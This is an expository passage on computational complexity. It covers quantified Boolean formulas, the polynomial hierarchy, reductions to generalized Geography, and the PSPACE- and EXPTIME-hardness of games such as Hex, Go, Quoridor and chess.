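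Savitch's algorithm saves memory by running the same test twice, while Stockmeyer and Meyer's formula stays short because it includes the test only once and lets the forall-player choose where to apply it. The formula also works unchanged for nondeterministic machines, as long as Step(a, b) is true for every next step the machine allows. Computational Complexity's *Foundations of Complexity Lesson 18* (2003) contrasts this with time, where theorists do not believe that a polynomial increase makes up for the loss of nondeterminism.

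In *Beyond NP* (2005), a survey of Stockmeyer's work, Fortnow writes that Stockmeyer and Meyer had found a new way to look at memory without realising it. Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Stockmeyer developed it in a 1981 paper on alternating machines, in which two opposing players make the choices. They proved that alternating machines can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that ordinary machines can solve with polynomial memory. The halving game shows how this is possible, because its players can settle a dispute about a computation of 2ˢ steps with only about s² binary choices.

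### How much memory TQBF needs

A polynomial-time algorithm for TQBF remains possible, but the reduction does give a lower bound on memory that depends on no conjecture.

By the space hierarchy theorem, some problem D can be solved in memory proportional to the input length n, but not in memory that grows more slowly than n. The reduction turns an input for D into a formula whose length N is about n², up to a logarithmic factor. An algorithm that decided TQBF in memory N⁰·⁴⁹ would therefore let us solve D in memory of about n⁰·⁹⁸, which is impossible. So no algorithm for TQBF can keep its memory below N⁰·⁴⁹ on all long formulas, and the same holds for any exponent under one half.

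The formula is so regular that the program for D can work out any symbol of it when needed, using only logarithmic memory. The program therefore doesn't have to store the whole formula, which would take memory n² and make the argument fail.

The recursive procedure needs about N memory, so the memory requirement is roughly between √N and N. The argument does not apply to satisfiability, because the hierarchy theorem gives a hard problem in PSPACE but does not give one in NP.

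The memory bound implies almost nothing about running time. Combined with Williams's 2025 simulation, it shows only that TQBF needs about N steps, the time it takes to read the formula. In 2008, Williams proved by a different method that quantified formulas in a succinct encoding need more than linear time.

Until October 2026, a much stronger bound rested on the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture which implies that TQBF needs time exponential in the number of variables because it includes satisfiability. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation of the hypothesis, which removes this argument. The new algorithm counts the assignments that satisfy a set of clauses but does not handle alternating quantifiers, so it does not show that TQBF is any easier than people thought.

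### Worst cases and growth

Completeness concerns the hardest formulas of each length. Even if P differs from PSPACE, some algorithm might quickly decide all but one in a million of the formulas of every length. The reduction produces formulas that describe computations, and formulas from other sources, such as Connect Four, may look nothing like them. Solvers decided most of the Connect Four formulas despite their size.

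In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow recalls a cartoon from Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 textbook on NP-completeness. In it, an employee who can't find a fast algorithm tells the boss that a crowd of famous computer scientists can't either. The implied advice was to give up once a problem turned out to be NP-complete. Fortnow now treats completeness as a reason to try other approaches, because good tools can often solve or approximate practical instances of satisfiability and the travelling-salesman problem.

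Completeness also concerns growth rates, which may not matter for any input that a computer could hold. OpenAI's new algorithm for satisfiability takes less than exponential time, but Szeider calculated from its parameters in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. A larger input would not fit in any computer's memory.

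The completeness proof does not show that TQBF is hard at any definite size, but such proofs exist for some problems. Fortnow describes how Stockmeyer gave one in his doctoral thesis for a much harder problem, deciding which sentences are true in a certain logic of the natural numbers. Any circuit that decides all such sentences of up to 616 symbols needs more than 10¹²³ gates. If each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit would fill the known universe, which Stockmeyer assumed had a radius of 11 billion light years. When Fortnow redid the calculation with a radius of 78 billion light years, the sentences had to be three symbols longer.

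### A fixed number of alternations

A block is a run of neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind. Formula A has three blocks and formula B has two. The reduction needs more blocks as s grows, about 40 for s = 20, so it doesn't work if the number of blocks has a fixed limit.

Meyer and Stockmeyer had come across problems with few quantifier blocks in 1972, when they tried to classify the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula is as short as possible. A formula is minimal if, for every shorter formula, there is an assignment on which the two differ. This statement has a "for every" followed by a "there is", and neither it nor its negation seems to have the short certificates that NP requires.

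They defined a series of classes for such problems. A problem is in Σₖ if its "yes" instances x are those for which

∃y₁ ∀y₂ ∃y₃ … R(x, y₁, …, yₖ)

is true. There are k alternating quantifiers, each yᵢ is a string of polynomial length, and a computer can check R in polynomial time. Σ₁ is NP. The classes Πₖ have the same definition but start with ∀, and together the classes make up the polynomial hierarchy. Any game or debate with a fixed number of turns, polynomially long moves and an efficient judge falls into one of its levels.

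Meyer and Stockmeyer showed that deciding formulas with k blocks, starting with ∃, is complete for Σₖ. Fortnow mentions a natural example at the third level, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which learning theorists use to measure how flexible a family of sets is. The dimension is at least d if there are d points such that, for every selection of them, some set in the family contains the selected points and none of the others. When a circuit describes the family, deciding whether the dimension is at least d is complete for Σ₃.

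The form of the matrix affects the number of quantifier blocks. If the matrix consists of clauses and the last block is ∀, universal reduction deletes that block. This reduces formula B to ∃x ∃z [x ∧ z ∧ ¬z], an instance of satisfiability. An even number of alternating blocks starting with ∃ ends with ∀, so the complete problem needs a different kind of matrix, such as an "or" of "and" terms.

If P equalled NP, the whole hierarchy would equal P. A polynomial-time test could replace the innermost quantifier together with R, another could replace the next quantifier, and so on through all k. This argument does not extend to TQBF, because the number of blocks can grow with the formula. Suppose each replacement squares the running time. Three replacements turn n into n⁸, and twenty turn it into n¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶. Both are polynomials, but if the number of blocks grows with the formula, the exponent grows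 too, and the bound is no longer polynomial. So P = NP is not known to imply P = PSPACE.

The polynomial hierarchy is contained in PSPACE. If the two were equal, TQBF would belong to some level Σₖ. Since every problem in the higher levels reduces to TQBF, the hierarchy would then stop at level k, and a fixed number of quantifier alternations would be enough for every problem in PSPACE.

### Clauses with two literals

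Some restrictions make TQBF easy even when the number of alternations is unlimited. Aspvall, Plass and Tarjan (1979), in *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Testing the Truth of Certain Quantified Boolean Formulas*, showed that formulas with at most two literals per clause can be decided in linear time. With three literals per clause, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

A clause with two literals amounts to a pair of implications. If x ∨ y is to be true and x is false, then y must be true, and the other way round. The algorithm draws a graph with two vertices for each variable, one for the variable and one for its negation, and an arrow for each implication. The matrix of formulas A and B gives six arrows:

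- x ∨ y gives ¬x → y and ¬y → x.
- ¬y ∨ z gives y → z and ¬z → ¬y.
- y ∨ ¬z gives ¬y → ¬z and z → y.

Two vertices belong to the same component if arrows lead from each to the other, which forces them to have the same value. Here y and z form one component, ¬y and ¬z form another, and x and ¬x are each on their own. Aspvall and colleagues proved that the formula is false exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

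- An ∃ variable is in the same component as its own negation, so it would have to be both true and false.
- A ∀ variable or its negation is in the same component as an ∃ variable, or its negation, that comes earlier in the order. The exists-player would have to match a value that the forall-player has not yet chosen.
- Arrows lead from one ∀ literal to another, for example from y to ¬y. The forall-player can then break the implication.

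None of these conditions holds in formula A. The variables y and z share a component, but z comes after y, so the exists-player can copy y's value. In formula B, z comes before y, so the second condition holds and the formula is false.

The algorithm also produces a winning strategy when the formula is true. It works backward along the arrows and marks each component true, false or contingent. A contingent component takes its value from the ∀ variable in it. On formula A, the algorithm marks x true and the component containing y and z contingent, which gives the strategy x = true, z = y.

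### Horn clauses

A Horn clause has at most one literal without a "not". For example, the Horn clause ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c means that if a and b are true, so is c. Hans Kleine Büning, Marek Karpinski and Andreas Flögel showed that quantified formulas made of Horn clauses can also be decided in polynomial time.

The reason is that the exists-player needs to prepare for only a few lines of play. If two assignments satisfy a Horn clause, so does the combined assignment that makes a variable true exactly when both make it true. In the example, where a and b together imply c, if a and b are true in the combined assignment, they are true in both original assignments, so c is true in both and therefore in the combined one.

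Suppose the exists-player has a strategy that wins whenever at most one ∀ variable is false. If y₂ and y₅ are both false, the exists-player can combine the replies from three lines of play: one where all the ∀ variables are true, one where only y₂ is false, and one where only y₅ is false. The exists-player doesn't need to know y₅ in advance, because until the forall-player sets it, the replies for the line where only y₅ is false are the same as those for the line where all are true.

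With 40 ∀ variables, a solver therefore has to consider 41 lines of play instead of about 1.1 trillion. Finding replies that win all 41 is a Horn satisfiability problem, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Formula A is not made of Horn clauses, because x ∨ y has two unnegated literals. Replacing x with the negation of a new variable w turns that clause into ¬w ∨ y and leaves the other two unchanged, so all three are Horn clauses. The change doesn't affect who wins, so a formula can belong to an easy class even if it doesn't appear to.

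Restricting how the variables interact helps less. Satisfiability is easy when the network of variables that share clauses has low treewidth, a measure of how close a network is to a tree. Guoqiang Pan and Moshe Vardi showed that for quantified formulas of bounded treewidth, the time needed grows with the number of quantifier alternations faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

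## Turning a formula into a position in Geography

In the word game Geography, players take turns naming places. Each name must begin with the last letter of the previous one, no name may be repeated, and a player who has no answer loses. Sipser's *Games, Generalized Geography* gives the sequence Boston, Nebraska, Alaska, Arkansas, San Francisco. Every quantified formula can be translated into a position in a generalized version of the game, and the first player can force a win from that position exactly when the formula is true.

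### The game on a graph

Geography can be played by moving a token on a directed graph, which is a set of nodes with arrows between them. Each place is a node, and an arrow runs from one place to another if the second may follow the first. Generalized Geography keeps the same rules but allows any directed graph and any start node. The players take turns moving the token along an arrow to an unused node, and a player who cannot move loses. The start node counts as used.

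Allowing any graph makes the game much harder to solve. In the word game, only the first and last letters of a name matter, so there are at most 26² = 676 kinds of name. A position consists of the current letter and the number of unused names of each kind. With N names, there are at most 26·(N + 1)⁶⁷⁶ positions, which is polynomial in N, though of very high degree. In a general graph, a position consists of the token's node and the set of used nodes, and there can be exponentially many such sets.

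Generalized Geography is in PSPACE because a game on N nodes lasts at most N − 1 moves. The player to move wins if some arrow leads to an unused node from which the opponent loses. A recursive procedure can check this by exploring one line of play at a time, as the procedure for formulas does. It stores the path so far and the arrow it is trying at each step, which takes memory of order N log N.

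Richard Karp suggested turning the word game into a game on graphs, according to *Winning the War by (Strategically) Losing Battles* (Burke, Ferland and Teng, 2021). Schaefer (1978) proved that the graph game is PSPACE-complete in *On the complexity of some two-person perfect-information games*. His rule forbids reusing an arrow (*On the shortest path game*, 2015). In *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard*, Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) forbid reusing a node instead, but still credit the theorem to Schaefer. The same construction works for both rules.

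### Building the graph

*PSPACE-Completeness. Games* (Minea, 2019) reproduces the version in Sipser's textbook, which starts from a formula made of clauses. The quantifiers must alternate, beginning and ending with ∃, and any formula can be put in this form by adding dummy variables. The exists-player moves first.

Each variable gets a diamond of four nodes: a top, a "true" side, a "false" side and a bottom. The player who sets the variable moves from the top to one of the sides. The next two moves, to the bottom and on to the top of the next diamond, are forced. Each diamond therefore takes three moves, and because three is odd, the other player makes the next choice.

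After the last diamond, the exists-player has to move to a node c. The forall-player moves from there to a clause, and the exists-player moves from the clause to one of its literals. Each literal has a single arrow, which leads back to the side of the diamond that makes it true. This is the graph for formula A:

```
x-top → x-true or x-false → x-bottom → y-top
y-top → y-true or y-false → y-bottom → z-top
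z-top → z-true or z-false → z-bottom → c

c → clause 1, clause 2 or clause 3

clause 1 (x ∨ y)    → literal x  → x-true
                    → literal y  → y-true
clause 2 (¬y ∨ z)   → literal ¬y → y-false
                    → literal z  → z-true
clause 3 (y ∨ ¬z)   → literal y  → y-true
                    → literal ¬z → z-false
```

The graph has 22 nodes, 12 in the diamonds and 10 for c, the clauses and the literals. It has 30 arrows: 15 in the first three lines, 3 from c, 6 from clauses to literals and 6 from literals back to the diamonds. In general, n variables and m clauses of three literals give 4n + 4m + 1 nodes and 5n + 7m arrows. A formula with 100 variables and 400 such clauses becomes a graph with 2,001 nodes and 3,300 arrows, so the translation is easily fast enough to count as a reduction.

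### Two plays for formula A

The token starts at x-top. In the two plays below, the players make the same choices except for the value of x.

| Move | Player | x = true | x = false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exists | x-true | x-false |
| 2 | forall | x-bottom | x-bottom |
| 3 | exists | y-top | y-top |
| 4 | forall | y-false | y-false |
| 5 | exists | y-bottom | y-bottom |
| 6 | forall | z-top | z-top |
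| 7 | exists | z-false | z-false |
| 8 | forall | z-bottom | z-bottom |
| 9 | exists | c | c |
| 10 | forall | clause 1 | clause 1 |
| 11 | exists | literal x | literal x |
| 12 | forall | stuck | x-true |
| 13 | exists | | stuck |

In the first play, the only arrow from literal x leads to x-true, which the exists-player used on move 1, so the forall-player loses. Choosing another clause would not have helped, because clause 2 contains ¬y and clause 3 contains ¬z, and both literals are true.

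In the second play, x-true is still free, so the forall-player can move there. The only arrow from x-true leads to x-bottom, which is already used, so the exists-player loses. The exists-player would have lost in the same way by moving to literal y on move 11, through y-true and y-bottom.

So the exists-player wins from a clause exactly when the clause contains a true literal, and the forall-player wins from c exactly when some clause is false. The player who wins the formula game therefore also wins in Geography. Formula A is true, so the exists-player can force a win from x-top.

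### What each part of the graph does

The ban on revisiting makes the players' earlier choices binding. The token reaches c under all eight assignments, so only the used nodes show which one the players chose. Without the ban, nobody could lose, because every node has an outgoing arrow.

On graphs without cycles, the token can't return to a node anyway, so a position is just the token's location. *On the shortest path game* notes that the game can be solved in polynomial time on such graphs. But Fraenkel and Simonson (1993), in *Geography*, proved that with two tokens it is PSPACE-complete even on these graphs. Each token can use up nodes that the other could have moved to, so a position again depends on which nodes have been visited.

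The forall-player chooses the clause, so it can pick any clause that is false. A single false clause among 400 is therefore enough for the exists-player to lose, although each play tests only one clause. If the exists-player chose the clause instead, it could win the second play by moving to clause 2, where ¬y is true. After the forall-player has chosen a clause, the exists-player chooses a literal in it, because a clause needs only one true literal.

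In Sipser's description of this ending, the forall-player claims that the clause is false, the exists-player claims that the literal is true, and "One of them is lying." The next move shows which, because the diamond records the value the players chose.

The literal nodes make the proof easier to follow but are not essential. Each clause could have arrows straight to the opposite sides of the diamonds, so that clause 1 leads to x-false and y-false. If x is true, x-false is free, so the exists-player moves there and the forall-player is stuck because x-bottom is already used. If x and y are both false, the exists-player is stuck at the clause. This version of formula A needs only 16 nodes and 24 arrows.

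Node c only gives the forall-player the choice of clause. Lichtenstein and Sipser don't need it because their formulas end with ∀, so the forall-player already has the move at the bottom of the last diamond. Formula B has this form once a dummy variable ∀u is inserted between x and z. The resulting graph has 25 nodes, and the forall-player can force a win by giving y the opposite value to z and then choosing whichever of clauses 2 and 3 is false.

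### Restricting the graph

A graph is planar if it can be drawn on paper without arrows crossing. Geography remains PSPACE-complete on planar graphs, and Lichtenstein and Sipser needed this planar version for their proof about Go.

The graph can be made planar by first placing the diamonds in a column, with the clauses and literals beside it. The arrows from literals to the near sides of the diamonds go straight across, and those to the far sides go around the top. The only arrows that then cross are those from literals back to the diamonds, and no play uses more than one of these. A small planar piece of graph can therefore replace each crossing, if it forces play straight through. In 2025, York University asked students to prove that if a player enters the piece from the west, both players must play so that the same player leaves it to the east.

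Lichtenstein and Sipser then add two more restrictions. The first is that the graph is bipartite, which means that its nodes form two groups and every arrow joins nodes in different groups, so only one player can ever move to a given node. The graph for formula A breaks this rule, because the exists-player moves to x-true in the diamond but the forall-player moves there at the end. Enlarging the diamonds for the ∃ variables fixes this.

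The second restriction is that no node touches more than three arrows. Chains of nodes with two options each can replace a node such as c, which has many options. After the first move, a player then has at most two options, so the difficulty does not come from having many moves to choose from.

The game does become easier when the graph resembles a tree. *On the shortest path game* credits Hans Bodlaender with an algorithm for the node version that takes linear time on graphs of bounded treewidth. But *Edge Geography is XNLP-hard for Pathwidth and in XP for Tree-Partition Width* (Høivik and Vågset, 2026) cites a proof by Albert Atserias and Sergi Oliva that quantified formulas remain PSPACE-complete even when their pathwidth, a stricter measure than treewidth, is constant. The graphs built from those formulas therefore cannot all have bounded treewidth unless P equals PSPACE. The construction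 connects the diamonds in the order of the quantifiers, which can produce a graph far from a tree even when the formula's clauses have a simple structure.

For Schaefer's rule, under which players use up arrows instead of nodes, Høivik and Vågset give strong evidence that low treewidth is not enough. A node with many arrows can be visited many times, so there is more history to track. If each node also has a limited number of arrows, linear time is possible again.

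### Without directions

In another version of the game, plain lines replace the arrows, and the token can cross them either way. Nodes still disappear after use, and the player who is stuck still loses. *Undirected edge geography* (Fraenkel, Scheinerman and Ullman, 1993) showed that this version can be solved in polynomial time.

The solution uses matchings, which are sets of lines where no two lines share a node. A maximum matching has as many lines as possible. The player to move wins exactly when every maximum matching includes a line that touches the token's node.

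When three nodes form a row a–b–c, each maximum matching is a single line, either a–b or b–c. Both matchings cover b, and a player who starts there does win, by moving to either end. The matching b–c misses a, and a player who starts at a loses, because the only move is to b and the opponent then moves to c.

Suppose first that every maximum matching covers the start node s. The player to move picks one of these matchings, M, and always moves the token to its current node's partner in M. After each of these moves the used nodes form complete pairs, so if the opponent moves to a node that M covers, its partner is free. The plan fails only if the opponent can reach a node v that M does not cover. The route from s to v would then alternate between lines in M and lines outside it, starting with one in M and ending with one outside. Removing the route's M lines from M and adding its other lines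 would give a matching of the same size that covers v but not s. By assumption no such matching exists, so the player to move always has a reply.

Now suppose that some maximum matching M misses s. This time the opponent always moves to the current node's partner in M. If the player who started could reach a node that M does not cover, the route there would alternate between lines outside M and lines in M, beginning and ending with lines outside M. It would therefore have one more line outside M than in M, and swapping the two sets would produce a larger matching, contradicting the choice of M as maximum. The opponent therefore always has a reply and wins.

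To find the winner, a computer finds a maximum matching of the graph, then deletes s and finds a maximum matching of what remains. If the second matching is smaller, every maximum matching of the original graph covers s. The computer can find both matchings in polynomial time, without searching through lines of play.

In *Juniper Green and the Gallai-Edmonds Decomposition*, Zeng (2026) applies the same idea to a school game about multiplication. Players take turns naming numbers from 1 to n, each a factor or a multiple of the last, with no repeats. The first player may start anywhere, and the winning openings are exactly the numbers that some maximum matching leaves unmatched. For n = 4, the pairs 1–3 and 2–4 include every number, so the second player wins by always naming the partner of the first player's number. For n = 5, the first player can open with 3. The second player must answer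 1, and the first player wins by naming 5.

The construction can fail if the graph's edges have no direction. The formula ∃z ∀y ∃x with the same matrix as formula A is false, like formula B, because z comes before y. The forall-player can therefore force a win on its directed graph, which again has 22 nodes. If the arrows become lines, however, a matching covers all 22 nodes, so the exists-player wins.

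Suppose the exists-player sets z to true and the forall-player answers by moving to y-false. The exists-player can now go backward along what used to be an arrow, from y-false to the literal ¬y in clause 2. The forall-player has to continue to clause 2, and the exists-player moves to the literal z. The only lines from there lead to clause 2 and z-true, which are both used, so the forall-player loses before either player has set x.

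### Small changes that make the undirected game hard again

If a small arrangement of undirected edges could always replace a directed edge, the directed game would reduce to the undirected one, which can be solved in polynomial time, and P would equal PSPACE. Slightly different rules allow such arrangements. A player who enters one from the wrong end loses, so with good play the token crosses it in only one direction.

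One such change is to give the nodes heights. Each move off a node lowers its height by one, the node disappears at zero, and the token may not drop more than one level at a time. If every height is 1, the game is the ordinary undirected one. Fox and Geissler (2021), in *On the Computational Complexities of Various Geography Variants*, found that heights of up to 2 leave the game solvable in polynomial time and that heights of up to 4 make it PSPACE-complete. Tennenhouse and Yoshiwatari (2026), in *The computational complexity of Undirected Vertex Geography with maximum height 3*, showed that heights of up to 3 already make it PSPACE-complete, even on planar graphs with at most three lines at each node.

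The undirected game also becomes PSPACE-complete if the player who cannot move wins instead of losing, as Renault and Schmidt proved in *On the Complexity of the Misère Version of Three Games* (2014).

The game also becomes PSPACE-complete if players use up lines instead of nodes. Fraenkel and colleagues found an exception for bipartite graphs, where the winner can be determined in polynomial time using linear algebra. But this exception requires the players to share a token. In *The Complexity of Undirected Partizan Edge Geography*, Okada (2026) proved that the game is PSPACE-complete when each player has a separate token, even on bipartite graphs with at most three lines at each node.

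The most surprising change is to play on two graphs at once, with the same rules on each. At each turn a player moves on whichever graph they like, and a player who cannot move on either loses. Burke and colleagues proved that deciding who wins is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE), although matchings can be used to find the winner on each graph alone. Knowing those separate results is not enough, because a player can leave a threat unanswered on one graph and move on the other, and may even benefit from deliberately losing on one.

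### Geography as a model of a dispute

Geography resembles a dispute in that each move has to answer the last one. A player can't change the subject, because the token's location determines which replies are legal. Players also can't repeat a move, and early choices can decide the game much later. The result for two graphs suggests how important the first rule is. People who disagree about two questions at once can often drop one and turn to the other, and allowing players to do the same in Geography is enough to make an easy game hard.

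The moves in Geography have no content. The node x-true gets its name from how we built the graph and is not a statement about x. A win shows that a formula is true only if someone has built the graph so that winning and truth coincide, as the reduction does. In the word game, answering "Nebraska" with "Alaska" doesn't refute anything, and naming the last place doesn't show that any claim is true. Argumentation theorists use graphs of arguments that attack one another, which are closer to real disputes because each node stands for an argument.

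Geography also fixes the legal replies in advance. Both players see the whole graph, so they cannot disagree about whether an arrow exists. The game needs no judge, because anyone can see when a player is stuck. In an actual argument, people often disagree about whether a reply is legitimate, because they dispute whether it addresses the objection or whether a speaker made the earlier commitment that an opponent now relies on.

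## Classifying Hex, Go and other games by their rules

Geography ends quickly because every move uses up a node. Chess has no such limit, since players can shuffle pieces back and forth indefinitely, so generalized chess is probably harder than Geography. A game's complexity class usually depends on a few of its rules, such as when play must stop and what each player can see.

### Placing a game in four steps

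1. Find a limit on how long play can last, by looking for something that moves use up, such as empty cells. If the limit is polynomial in the size of the board, the recursive procedure for formulas also solves the game in polynomial memory.
2. Check whether both players see every move, because the recursive procedure assumes that they do.
3. Check for dice, shuffled cards or any other source of chance.
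4. Reduce a problem already known to be hard to the game.

The first three steps show only how hard the game could be. Showing that it is hard requires a reduction, because an easy game can also be short and have no secrets or luck. Taking matches from a pile is an example.

The board game Quoridor is tricky to classify because its pawns can move back and forth forever. Each player has one pawn on a 9×9 board and tries to reach the opposite side, and on each turn a player moves the pawn or places a permanent wall. Until someone places the next wall, there are only 81 × 80 × 2 = 12,960 positions, counting whose turn it is. A computer can label all of them in a table and make a recursive call for each wall that a player could place. The calls nest only as deep as the number of walls, so polynomial memory is enough. Repetition prevents this method from working in polynomial memory only when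 the reversible part of the position has exponentially many states.

The fourth step is easier if the starting problem already resembles a board game. Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, describe one called Constraint Logic, in which players reverse arrows on a planar graph. Each arrow has weight 1 or 2, and the arrows pointing into any node must have a total weight of at least 2. If a node has arrows of weights 1, 1 and 2, the heavy arrow can point outward only when both light ones point inward, so the node works like "and". A node with three arrows of weight 2 works like "or". To prove a game hard, it is enough to build a few such nodes from the game's pieces. Because the graph is planar, there are no crossings to build. If players may reverse each arrow only once, the two-player version is PSPACE-complete, and *PSPACE-Complete Two-Color Placement Games* (2016) notes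 that six kinds of node are enough. If they may reverse arrows repeatedly, it is EXPTIME-complete.

### Hex and the stolen strategy

Two players, Red and Blue, play Hex on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, traditionally 11×11. They take turns placing a stone on any empty cell, and stones never move or leave the board. Red tries to connect the top and bottom sides with an unbroken chain of red stones, and Blue tries to connect the left and right sides. A game on an n×n board lasts at most n² moves, so generalized Hex is in PSPACE.

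Hex cannot end in a draw. Once the board is full, Red has won if the red cells connected to the top side reach the bottom. If they don't, the blue cells bordering them form a chain from left to right, so Blue has won. This depends on the cells being hexagons, because on a board of squares four cells can meet at a corner with alternating colours, and then neither player's chain gets through.

John Nash, who reinvented Hex as a student at Princeton in the late 1940s, proved that the first player can always win from the empty board. Hex has no draws, so exactly one player has a winning strategy. Suppose it is the second player. The first player can then place a stone anywhere and follow the second player's strategy from that point on. If the strategy calls for the cell where the extra stone already is, the first player puts a stone on any other empty cell. As *A Brief Review of Fixed Points,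 Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) explains, an extra stone of your own never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win too. Both players can't win, so the second player has no winning strategy.

This proof establishes that the first player can win from an empty board of a million by a million cells, but it doesn't show how. It doesn't even identify a good opening move, because the stolen strategy turns out not to exist. Nobody knows a general way to find the winning moves in polynomial time.

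People have found explicit strategies for small boards. On the 3×3 board, the first player takes the centre, which touches two cells on the left side and two on the right. Whenever the opponent takes one cell of either pair, the first player takes the other and so ends up with a chain of three stones. *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza, 2026) proves without a computer search that the first player on the 5×5 board can guarantee a winning chain of at most seven stones, and cannot guarantee a shorter one.

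Computers have gone further, finding all the winning openings on boards up to 9×9 and four on the 10×10 board, according to Fabiano and Hayward's *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune* (2020). *Expected Work Search* (2024) still gave 10×10 as the state of the art. Its program examined over 93 million positions to solve the 6×6 board without any knowledge of Hex, but only 26 when given some basic patterns.

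Nash's argument also works for some other games, but not all. Bonnet, Jamain and Saffidine (2016), in *On the Complexity of Connection Games*, proved that it does not fully apply to the connection games Havannah, TwixT or Slither, although all three are PSPACE-complete like Hex.

### Why Hex positions are hard

Once a game of Hex is under way, the two players' situations are no longer symmetric, so neither can copy the other's strategy. Shimon Even and Robert Tarjan studied positions of this kind in 1976, using arbitrary graphs instead of boards. The players take turns colouring one node each. White tries to join two given nodes by a path of white nodes, and Black tries to prevent it. Even and Tarjan proved that deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete, even if no node touches more than five others. If the players colour edges instead of nodes, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The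 reverse is true of Undirected Geography, which is easy when moves use up nodes and hard when they use up edges.

A reduction from formulas has to overcome the players' freedom in Hex. A formula fixes the order in which the variables get their values, but a Hex player may take any open node at any time. Threats can take away this freedom, and two small pieces of graph show how:

- Suppose two open nodes p and q lie in a row between s and t, so that s–p–q–t is a path. If White takes either one, White threatens to win with the other, so Black must take it at once. White has chosen which of the two to own, as the exists-player chooses between x and ¬x.
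- Suppose instead that p and q lie side by side, each joining the same two groups of white nodes, and that White loses if Black separates these groups. If Black takes either node, White must take the other. This time Black has made the choice, like the forall-player.

A full reduction also has to make the players use such pieces in the right order and connect the chosen nodes to the clauses, so the published constructions are much more elaborate.

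Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that deciding who wins a Hex position is PSPACE-complete on the ordinary board too. His main step was proving this for planar graphs, because connections can't cross on a flat board. Carboni and Muscillo (2026), in *One Hex reduction to rule them all*, point out that Reisch's planar version stays PSPACE-complete when every open node touches at most three others. They use this version to prove that Quoridor is PSPACE-complete, shortly after another group proved it in a different way. Each open node becomes a small chamber where up to three corridors meet. White can secure the way through with one wall. Black needs two walls to seal the chamber, but once Black has placed the first, White can't prevent the second. Neither player can block the corridors, because the existing walls leave no room for another one across them.

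The hardness proofs don't rule out a simple winning strategy from the empty Hex board. Such a strategy only needs to handle positions that can arise when the first player follows it, and these may not include the positions used in the proofs.

### A race to save a group in Go

In Go, players take turns placing a stone on a point of a grid or passing. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and then removes the group. A group that surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

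Lichtenstein and Sipser turn a planar Geography graph into a Go position with a white group so large that its survival decides the game. Black has almost surrounded this group. Its only escape is through a gap in Black's wall, which leads to a network of narrow channels with the same shape as the graph. White wins if the group can connect to another white group that has two eyes.

At a junction where White chooses the direction, White plays a stone that threatens to capture three black stones and reach safety, so Black must block. White then extends into the chosen channel, and Black must block again. A player who does anything else loses within a few moves. At other junctions, Black chooses the direction.

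The position also has to record which nodes the players have used. When play passes through a test junction, it leaves a white stone and a black stone there. If play later enters the junction from the side, Black can complete the capture if those stones are there, and White escapes if they are not. Black therefore wins the Go position exactly when the exists-player wins the formula.

Lichtenstein and Sipser proved that Go is PSPACE-hard but could not show that it is in PSPACE. Captures make points empty again, so a game on an n×n board can last much longer than n² moves. On the 19×19 board, a game in which no position recurs can last more than 10⁴⁸ moves.

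Endgames in Go are often much simpler, because safe stones divide the board into separate areas in which few moves remain. But Wolfe proved in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* (2002) that working out who wins is PSPACE-hard even then. As with Geography on two graphs, a player who understands each area separately still has to decide which area to play in next.

### Kos and exponential time

In a ko, a player captures a single stone, and the opponent could restore the previous position by immediately capturing back. The basic ko rule makes the opponent play somewhere else first. A ko therefore acts as a switch that the players can flip repeatedly, but not on consecutive moves.

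Kos can represent Boolean variables. In a mailing-list discussion started by Castelán Castro (*Paper “Complexity of Go” by Robson*, 2018), Marcel Crâşmaru and John Tromp worked through a position with three kos, x, y and z. A ko counts as true when White holds it, and White can save a threatened group if (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) is true. At the start, only x is true, and Black has just taken y, so White can't take it back yet. White takes z instead, which makes both clauses true. Black answers by taking x, which makes the first clause false. White can now take y, which makes both clauses true regardless of x and z. Black can't retake y immediately, so the group escapes.

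Each variable in a quantified formula gets a value only once, but kos in Go let the players change values back and forth, and the game can go on for exponentially many moves. J. M. Robson used kos in 1983 to prove that generalized Go is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules, which ban only immediate recapture.

Exponential time is enough for games of this kind because a computer can list all the positions and label them as won or lost, working backward from the end as with the pile of matches. If play can go on forever, some positions may never get a label, and neither player can force a win from those. The labelling also takes exponential memory. The recursive procedure for formulas may need exponential memory too, because it has to remember one full line of play, which may be exponentially long.

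A dispute about a long computation shows why games of this kind can be so hard. In the halving game for PSPACE, the exists-player could name a whole configuration of the machine. A computation that takes 2ⁿ steps may use about 2ⁿ memory cells, so a configuration may be too long to name. But the players can argue about one cell at a time:

1. The exists-player claims that cell i contains a certain symbol at step t.
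2. To support this, the exists-player states what cell i and its two neighbours contained at step t − 1.
3. The forall-player picks one of these three claims to challenge, and the argument continues from there until it reaches the input, which both players can look up.

If a claim is false, at least one of the three claims offered in its support is false too, so the forall-player can always challenge a false one. A position consists of little more than i and t, which take about 2n bits, but the argument can last 2ⁿ rounds.

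In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on an n×n board is EXPTIME-complete. In their version, each side has one king, and the numbers of other pieces grow with the board. Because P and EXPTIME are known to differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide every position in generalized chess. For Hex, the same conclusion depends on the unproven assumption that P differs from PSPACE.

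Standard chess allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, report that generalized chess is only PSPACE-complete under a rule of this kind whose limit grows polynomially with the size of the board. The same is true of checkers.

### What a ban on repetition does

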